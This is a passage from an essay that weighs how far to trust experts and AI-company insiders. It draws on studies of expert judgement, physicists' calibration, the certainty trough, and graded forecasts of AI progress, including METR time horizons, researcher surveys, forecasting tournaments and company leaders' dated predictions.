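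Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. Feedback misled the German physicists in a similar but milder way, since the slow progress of the small project they had asked for seemed to prove them right.

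According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau found skill in physicists, mathematicians, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, among others. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most professions have it. Neither the professionals nor the people who consult them can easily tell where the limits of that skill are.

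Heisenberg belonged on both lists that evening at Farm Hall. He was working as a physicist when he estimated the critical mass, but as an intelligence analyst, with no training and hardly any information, when he judged what the Americans could have built. He sounded equally sure of himself in both roles, but his confidence was weak evidence that he was right. Kahneman and Klein report that people's confidence depends more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is.

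Their two conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without any working, and are less useful for judging a worked estimate. Frisch and Peierls had no feedback on critical masses, because nobody had assembled one, yet their calculation was a far better guide than the common guess of tons. Someone who has done the calculation can be right about a thing nobody has seen, provided the inputs are roughly right.

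### Twenty years of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known long test of expert forecasts and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. From the mid-1980s he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked them for the probabilities of different outcomes, usually that something would stay about the same, increase or decrease. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 forecasts.

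The experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not happen. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own areas than well-informed people from other fields, though they beat undergraduates.

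Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast years ahead, so "the task is simply impossible". This may be too strong. In a later tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, many of whom stayed ahead of the other participants from one year to the next. But most of the questions resolved within about a year, so the results do not show that anyone can forecast politics a decade ahead.

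The success of the simple rules should not be very surprising. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with those of a formula. The formula did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, while the professionals did better in only 8. When cues are weak, a formula has an advantage because it uses them the same way every time, but the advantage lasts only as long as conditions do not change enough to make the formula obsolete.

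### Physicists' error ranges

Tetlock's experts were forecasting events they did not control and could not measure. A better comparison for Heisenberg's estimate of the critical mass is physicists' published measurements of quantities in their own field. Physicists give each value with an error range, which shows how confident they are, and others can check that range against later, better measurements.

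*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, by Henrion and Fischhoff (1986, reprinted 2002), checked how often results fell outside physicists' published ranges. About 2 percent should fall outside an accurate 98 percent range. Among 306 estimates of the properties of particles, 7 percent did. In seven other sets, each of 14 to 40 estimates, the share ran from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent. When psychologists ask ordinary people for 98 percent ranges on facts that can be looked up, 20 to 45 percent of the true values typically fall outside. Physicists were therefore better calibrated than most people, but results still fell outside their ranges several times as often as they should have.

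Henrion and Fischhoff also plotted measurements of the speed of light by year. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how the results on the graph cluster around one value for many years and then jump to another, often many error ranges away. Results from between 1935 and 1941 agreed on a speed 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. If the laboratories' mistakes had been independent, the results should have been scattered around the true value.

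Richard Feynman suggested how such clusters form. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6 percent, three times his stated uncertainty, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. *Hubble tensions* (2022), a statistical history of measurements of how fast the universe expands, quotes Feynman's account of the measurements that followed. He said that physicists who got a figure well above Millikan's assumed they had made a mistake and looked for it, but looked less hard when their figure was close to his. One of Henrion and Fischhoff's cases supports this. Physicists comparing two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, knew that the ratio should be one. Given their own error ranges, the odds against their results being as close to one as they were stood at 200 to 1.

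These cases are few, but a much larger study supports the same conclusion. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and other fields. For seven physical constants, 7.8 percent of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. If errors were normally distributed, fewer than one pair in a million would. Measurements of the gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, account for much of this, but Bailey found no sign that scientists measure important quantities more reliably than others. He also found something like fractionated expertise in institutions. Six leading national laboratories agreed with one another about as well as their stated uncertainties implied on physical standards such as length and mass, but not on chemical analyses such as the amount of mercury in salmon.

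Physicists' ranges are too narrow partly because of how they estimate them. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that a laboratory often bases its error estimate on a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating a measurement shows how much the results scatter, but it cannot reveal a fault that affects every run equally. Bailey gives the example of a particle accelerator near Geneva, where current leaking from the local electric railway flowed through the machine and disturbed its magnetic field. Nobody thought about the trains during the accelerator's first five years. From about 2000, astronomers measuring the expansion of the universe tried to deal with such faults by comparing several independent methods and making a separate, cautious allowance for anything they might have missed.

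The physicists in these studies were too sure of their results, even though they were publishing on quantities they worked on themselves and rivals could embarrass them for mistakes. Experts are unlikely to do better in conversation. But most of these errors were small compared with the quantity itself, whereas Heisenberg overestimated the critical mass by a factor of 20 or more. Ordinary overconfidence is a reason to widen an insider's stated range, but it doesn't explain an error that large.

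### The certainty trough

Most people who make decisions about a technology did not build it and have to rely on what others tell them. In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book on the guidance of nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that some of these people are more certain about the technology than its builders are. Those who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew which assumptions were doubtful. Those who belonged to the same programme but only used the figures tended to trust them. People outside the programme, or committed to a rival weapon such as the bomber, were also doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore starts high, dips and rises again, and MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

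If the idea holds for an AI company, the researchers who train and test a model will be fairly unsure what it can do. Managers, sales staff and investors, who see the results but not the problems behind them, will be more certain. Outsiders who distrust the company or favour another approach will doubt its claims most. Anyone who wants to know what a model can do should then talk to the people who ran the tests, and not be too impressed if their managers sound surer.

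A recent case fits the first part of the prediction. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore get the conclusions without much of the material that made the researchers uncertain, which is how a trough could form. But the assessment does not show whether Anthropic's managers or investors were more certain than the researchers.

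The general evidence for the trough is modest. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, describes the graph as schematic and says only that several pieces of research suggest the pattern. In a 2005 study, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the idea by observing and interviewing climate modellers, and found it too simple. Many people at different sites contribute to a climate model, so it was hard to separate producers of the knowledge from its users. The modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' shortcomings. Both problems are likely in AI, where researchers use the models they build in their own work, and users try them on far more tasks than the builders could.

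Even where the trough exists, it describes how certain people are, not how accurate they are. The physicists who measured the constants may have been less certain of the values than the engineers who looked them up in a handbook, but the physicists' error ranges were still too narrow.

The certainty trough partly fits the Farm Hall group's views on isotope separation. Bagge, who had worked on it, wanted more support for it, while Heisenberg, who knew it secondhand, had dismissed it as too difficult. But the whole group had doubted that anybody could finish a bomb during the war, so on that central question the men closest to the problem were almost as certain as Heisenberg.

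### How quickly knowledge goes stale

The critical mass of uranium-235 was the same in 1945 as in 1940, so an old estimate of it was wrong only if it had been wrong when it was made. Heisenberg's picture of American physics was probably out of date by 1945, six years after his last visit. Most of the time, an AI expert's knowledge can go out of date in the same way, because the systems keep changing.

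Fast change also spoils the feedback that experts learn from. Someone who predicts each January what AI systems will be able to do a year later needs a decade to collect ten results. By the time each result arrives, the newest systems may work differently, so the lesson may not apply to them. Fast change does help with short-range forecasting, because it raises many questions that can be settled within three months. A forecaster can therefore build up a record on short-range questions much sooner than on long-range ones.

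The effect on an expert's existing knowledge is easier to calculate. METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure of about 3.6 months. An estimate that was once correct becomes too low by a factor of 2^(age of estimate / doubling time). After six months, that factor is about 3.2 at the faster rate (2^(6/3.6)) and about 1.8 at the slower one (2^(6/7)).

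| Age of the view | Error if horizons double every 7 months | Error if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | About 100 times |

Suppose an official tried the best model in June, when its horizon was eight hours, and formed a sound opinion of it. By December, at the faster rate, the best model's horizon would be about 25 hours. The official's opinion would still describe the June model accurately, but it would be a poor guide to what people could buy by then. After two years, the opinion would be off by a larger factor than the gap Hahn noticed between 50 kilograms and two tons.

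The calculation is fairly robust to mistakes in the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10 percent would put the six-month error at a factor of between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the faster rate.

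Time horizon is only one measure of ability, and it is based mostly on software tasks. A threefold increase does not make a model three times as useful, and some abilities may hardly change in six months. People who know the trend can also allow for it, so the calculation applies to someone who relies on a remembered impression. That person will underestimate models as long as they keep improving. People who allow for the trend can instead overestimate future progress, as Herbert Simon did when he assumed that early progress in AI would continue.

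Insiders usually have more current knowledge because they can use models before release. If a company's staff work with a model three months before the public gets one as good, they are ahead by a factor of about 1.8 at the faster rate. But in a field changing this fast, when someone last seriously tested a model can matter more than where they work. An executive who last tried a difficult task on a model half a year ago is further behind than a customer who tried one last week.

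### Weighting experts by their record

If confidence and reputation are poor guides, one remedy is to test the experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, set out the best-known method in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. An analyst who wants a range for some unknown quantity also asks each expert test questions on the same subject. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, and the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the answer.

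Cooke then gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well just by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, though anyone whose calibration falls below a threshold may get zero weight. The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

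With twenty test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about eighteen of the answers. Such an expert would miss eight or more only about once in 2,400 tests. An expert whose ranges contained only twelve answers would therefore have almost no influence on the result under this system, and a reputation like Heisenberg's would not change that.

Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method in 2017. They used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to test the weighted answers. On a score that combined calibration and information, performance weighting beat a plain average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated than the plain average. The gain was real but modest, and Cooke was assessing his own method.

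The method needs suitable test questions. These exist for the present abilities of AI systems, because an analyst could ask experts for ranges on benchmark results that nobody has published yet. Insiders might already know some of those results, so the analyst would need to choose tests that the insiders' company had not run. There are no comparable questions with known answers for predicting when AI will be able to do most office work. An expert who is good at predicting next month's scores may have no skill at predicting the next decade, and a record earned on last year's systems may be out of date.

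A German official in 1942 could have asked the physicists to give ranges for quantities their experiments were about to measure. Comparing those ranges with the measurements would have given him some idea of how far to trust a range for the critical mass, if anyone had offered him one. He could not have tested the physicists' judgements about the American project this way, because he had no means of checking the answers.

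## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Several groups have tested forecasts of AI progress much as Tetlock tested political ones. Few of the forecasters worked at the companies that build the newest systems, so their scores are better evidence about experts in general than about insiders. Leaders of those companies have also made public predictions for specific dates, some of which have passed.

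### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked scientists who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. She received 352 replies. The essayist Scott Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He could score twelve milestones, and the median forecast was too early for six and too late for six. The only result outside the researchers' 90 percent ranges was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

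That record looks worse now, because it covered only the forecasts that had come due. The median researcher in 2016 did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066, which was about forty years too late. By the summer of 2026, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers had verified.

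In the summer of 2022, Grace put the same questions to 740 researchers, most of them new to the survey. When Alexander graded their answers a year later, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey ended, accounted for five of them. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

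The score of nine to nothing is partly an artefact, because no median date in the 2022 survey fell before 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could only be early or not yet due. The researchers' ranges are better evidence against them. If they had been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived by the date they had given a 10 percent chance, but eight did. A single product was responsible for most of those eight, so they were not separate surprises.

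Some of the researchers' errors were about milestones AI had already reached. In 2022, their median forecast for when a program would beat a World Series of Poker champion was 2027, but one had done so in 2019. Alexander notes that many of the people surveyed had built a computer-vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars. They were insiders in their own part of AI but apparently did not follow the rest very closely. He does not report how many worked at the companies training the largest models.

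The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 Grace asked researchers about human-level AI in two ways. The median answer was 2061 when the question was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 when it was when they could do the same for every occupation. The answers are 77 years apart, though both questions describe nearly the same event. Few of the researchers can have had a worked estimate, or the two dates would have been closer.

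Alexander suspects that many of the researchers were picking a number of years that sounded right for a problem of that difficulty. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless might say "six years" whenever anybody asks, which would have meant 2022 in the 2016 survey and 2028 in the 2022 survey. The median forecast became three years later between the two surveys, about half the six-year shift that this habit alone would produce. The habit could therefore have produced a respectable score for 2016 and a very poor one for 2022 without the researchers' judgement getting any worse.

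### Experts and superforecasters in the same tournament

Also in the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, began a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

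Four of the questions asked what AI systems would be able to do. Three used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
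|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both had good reason to be accurate, so motive doesn't explain their errors. But all four outcomes followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. That improvement also upset the answers to Grace's second survey.

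Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts lost their advantage on other topics, such as climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts' forecast of the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

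The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. Specialists may generally hope for more from their own field than outsiders do, but that is a guess from only two fields. Whether this makes their forecasts more accurate depends on how fast the field then moves. The 80 experts included specialists in climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the institute's summary does not separate staff of AI companies from the rest.

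As in Tetlock's earlier study, simple rules were hard to beat. The typical forecaster did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate. Accuracy on the short-range questions was almost unrelated to people's views on the danger from AI by 2100, so the tournament's results do not yet show whose views on that danger to trust.

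### The forecasts for 2025

After the underestimates of 2022, another group of forecasters did much better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would be at the end of that year, and 421 took part. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 73 percent claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. The participants also expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

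| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
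| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. On the other benchmarks, progress exceeded the forecast twice and fell short once, which looks more like scatter than a bias in one direction. These forecasters had an advantage over the researchers of 2022 because they were predicting only a year ahead, on tests with a visible trend.

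They were much worse at forecasting revenue, which was almost twice what they predicted, partly because their starting figure was out of date. Epoch AI calculates that revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But even starting from that figure and expecting revenue to triple would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew nearly fivefold. The same people expected public worry about technology to rise far more than it did. Being good at forecasting benchmark scores evidently does not make people good at forecasting what customers will pay or what voters will care about.

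People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the influential scenario *AI 2027*, is among the groups that expect the fastest progress. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the staff who gave their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. That is a strong result for a small group, although it covers only the people who chose to be named. Each did worst on a benchmark where he had overestimated progress.

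### The first results for 2026

Experts' forecasts of AI progress for 2026 have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who give forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In late 2025 the institute asked them about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

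The five-year error sounds more dramatic than it was. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent meant solving five. A single lucky solution would raise the score by almost seven percentage points. But the median expert had forecast about two correct answers in 2026, and luck alone probably does not explain five.

A second case followed in spring, when the institute asked about a stricter form of METR's time horizon, which uses a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50 percent. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours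 and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecasts were only about 20 minutes higher, with nearly eight months of the year left. If this stricter horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December.

Even people who follow AI for a living have underestimated its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions for the year. She gave AI an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks by December, and a 20 percent chance for each of five harder ones. When she rescored the predictions in August on Planned Obsolescence, AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old might, and several systems had got perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. She thought AI had probably also made a simple game of commercial quality, but no AI had organised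 a wedding from start to finish. The harder mathematical task, writing a paper fit for a top journal, was "beaten in spirit", though some people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Her ten forecasts only mildly support that. Her probabilities implied an expected five successes by the end of the year, four from the easier tasks and one from the harder ones. By mid-August she had about four, two of them debatable. Her separate forecast of the time horizon is clearer evidence, because it already looked too low by early March. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to suit AI. In January, several people she respects told her she was probably too bullish.

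Forecasters have also overestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial of whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 27 percent of those with AI would succeed. Only about 5 percent did, no better than the group without AI. Superforecasters expected 16 percent, while virologists, who knew the work best, expected 40 percent.

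Part of the virologists' mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do even without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. More importantly, the forecasters erred in one direction on the benchmark, which measures the model alone, and in the other on the trial, which measured what a person could get done with the model's help.

### Whether company staff forecast better

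None of these results shows how the builders of frontier AI systems compare with everyone else. The institute's standing panel is the best place to look, because it started with 76 members from industry, though only 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Not all the industry members answer every round. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports on one round, 57 of the 277 expert respondents were industry professionals.

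There are no published accuracy scores by professional group. When the institute reported on its fourth round, it had not yet identified the most accurate forecasters. Scores might not separate the groups much, because their forecasts have been so similar. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists in the first three rounds, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

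That similarity is mildly surprising, since one would expect staff with access to unreleased models to know something the others do not. Perhaps most of the industry members had no such access, or perhaps the questions concerned a time so far ahead that it made no difference. There were also only twenty of them, so any advantage they had could easily disappear in an average of 76. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would ask staff of the leading companies and well-informed outsiders the same questions about the next six months and leave out any result the staff had already seen.

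### A revision prompted by inside data

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of work with access to internal data, gave outsiders an unusual view of what insiders could see. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main result. A combined score of Anthropic's models on many tests had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

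Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the most bullish of them, had until then put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

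METR's findings had surprised them. They calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures imply roughly the same factor, since progress at 1.9 times the earlier speed is an increase of 0.9, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4 percent.

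The factor of 1.7 is fairly sensitive to its inputs. With the same 80 percent share, METR's lowest alternative of 1.1 would give an AI speed-up of only about 1.08, while the highest would give about 2.5. So the model may have failed badly or hardly at all, depending on a measurement that few people can check. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

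The group's earlier record is hard to describe as simply too bullish or too cautious. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Yet by November they thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

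Their dates have also moved. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came three months later. Forecasters should respond to evidence, even if that means revising often, but the size of this revision suggests that the August forecast was less secure than its authors felt.

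*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several forecasts that other observers shortened after METR's report, along with the objections of many sceptics. The forecast for 2027 cannot be scored yet, but the episode does show that inside access mattered. The acceleration had begun about a year before the report, and people inside Anthropic could have seen signs of it while some of the best-informed outsiders still thought it unlikely. It is not known whether staff did see it and forecast accordingly.

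### Leaders' predictions with dates

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code." He did not specify whose code. LessWrong user jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, marked this one false "in the relevant sense" when it came due in September. She thought it more sensible to count code that large companies had adopted than every line a machine had produced. One reader replied that counting lines was a natural reading of Amodei's words, though he too thought Amodei had probably been wrong.

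Anthropic has since published figures about itself, and news outlets have reported others. The early and middle figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, The Decoder and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). The last comes from the company's filing to sell shares, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item.

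| When | Share written by Claude | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Low single digits | Code merged into Anthropic's main codebase |
| About the end of 2025 | Roughly 90% | The code of one product, Claude Code |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Code merged into the main codebase |
| Spring 2026 | Over 90% | The same plus scripts and experiments, by the leadership's estimate |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase |

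Amodei's own company reached his figure on its main codebase some time between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after he spoke rather than the three to six he predicted. He correctly foresaw a very large change when Claude's share was still tiny, but he expected it too soon. For the Claude Code team alone, he was only a few months late. There is no comparable figure for all the world's software, so nobody can say whether the broadest version of his prediction has come true yet.

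The share of code that Claude writes is also easy to misread. In the third quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude had written 90 percent of it, the remaining tenth would still be more than four and a half times everything an engineer produced in 2024. Claude's true share must have been closer to 98 percent, unless engineers were writing much more code themselves or the two figures count different things. Either way, the percentage is a poor measure of who is doing the work. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) gave the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. Amodei has said that a company whose AI writes 90 percent of the code usually needs just as many engineers, who edit the code, write the hardest parts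 or supervise the models.

OpenAI's forecast did better, by its own account. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a real AI researcher by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

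Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The complaint is fair, especially since Altman didn't say how to test for an "intern" when he announced the goal. OpenAI did publish some of its evidence, including some less flattering parts. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents did. Interns also need correcting, so none of this refutes the claim, but it is hard to think of a result that would have forced OpenAI to admit failure.

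Altman's statement also differs from an ordinary forecast because he was partly describing a plan. He said the two goals had been the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme. A company can move people and computers to meet a target, so its leaders can predict better than outsiders whether it will succeed.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." jessicata graded this mostly false but allowed that it was hard to judge, because by 2025 models were better than nearly everyone at some things and worse than most people at others. Musk then said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive in 2025 and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Unlike his first prediction, which was hedged and used a vague term, this one is clearly defined and treats arrival by the end of 2026 as certain.

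Three predictions are far too few to establish a track record. In jessicata's larger collection, most of the predictions that came due in 2025 overestimated AI, but she notes a selection effect, since people who make striking short-range predictions tend to expect striking things. One exception was Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who predicted that no single system would manage more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025. Jessicata marked him correct.

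Even with a complete list of predictions, counting hits would not show how good a forecaster is, because some predictions are much easier than others. The State of AI Report's *Predictions*, which grades the forecasts in an annual review of the field, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among those made from 2018 to 2024. Its authors note that they could have scored better by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Judging calibration requires probabilities, which company leaders seldom give.

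### What people stand to gain

Leaders of AI companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate. Predicting rapid progress can attract investors, customers and recruits, and may also motivate staff or persuade a government to act soon. The German physicists of 1942 also had reasons to promote their work.

Insiders also have reasons to understate, though these are less obvious. A company that admits to a dangerous capability invites regulation and lawsuits, and one that reveals how fast it is moving also informs its rivals. An executive who names a date can look foolish when it passes. The pressures to overstate and to understate need not cancel out, because they probably affect different statements. The same company might exaggerate how soon its models will do office work and play down how well they could break into a computer network.

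In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much of the company's own development Claude was doing and warned that people might lose control of AI that could build its successors. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. The document can be read cynically as an advertisement or sympathetically as a warning against the company's own interest, so considering Anthropic's motives does little to settle how far to trust it.

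It is more useful to ask what insiders stand to lose by making a false statement. Amodei risked little more than embarrassment with his prediction about code. The figure of over 90 percent for September 2026 deserves more trust, partly because it describes something that had already happened. It also appeared in a share filing, and a company can face legal claims if its filing misleads investors. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) uses the same filing to describe the company's risks, such as very large commitments to buy computing capacity. Legal liability makes a false number less likely, but a company can still choose the number that sounds best.

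Independent forecasters have interests too. The members of the AI Futures Project want governments and companies to slow AI development, and a forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 makes their case more urgent. To their credit, they also weakened that case by publishing their finding that progress in 2025 had fallen well short of their scenario.

People who correct for insiders' motives that they have only guessed at can make their own estimates less accurate. In the AI Digest survey, many respondents lowered their forecasts for Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity contest tasks, because they thought AI companies would hesitate to report high scores that might make a model look dangerous. The best reported score was 20 points above the median forecast, the largest error on any of the five benchmarks.

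## How AI builders judge the help they get from their own systems

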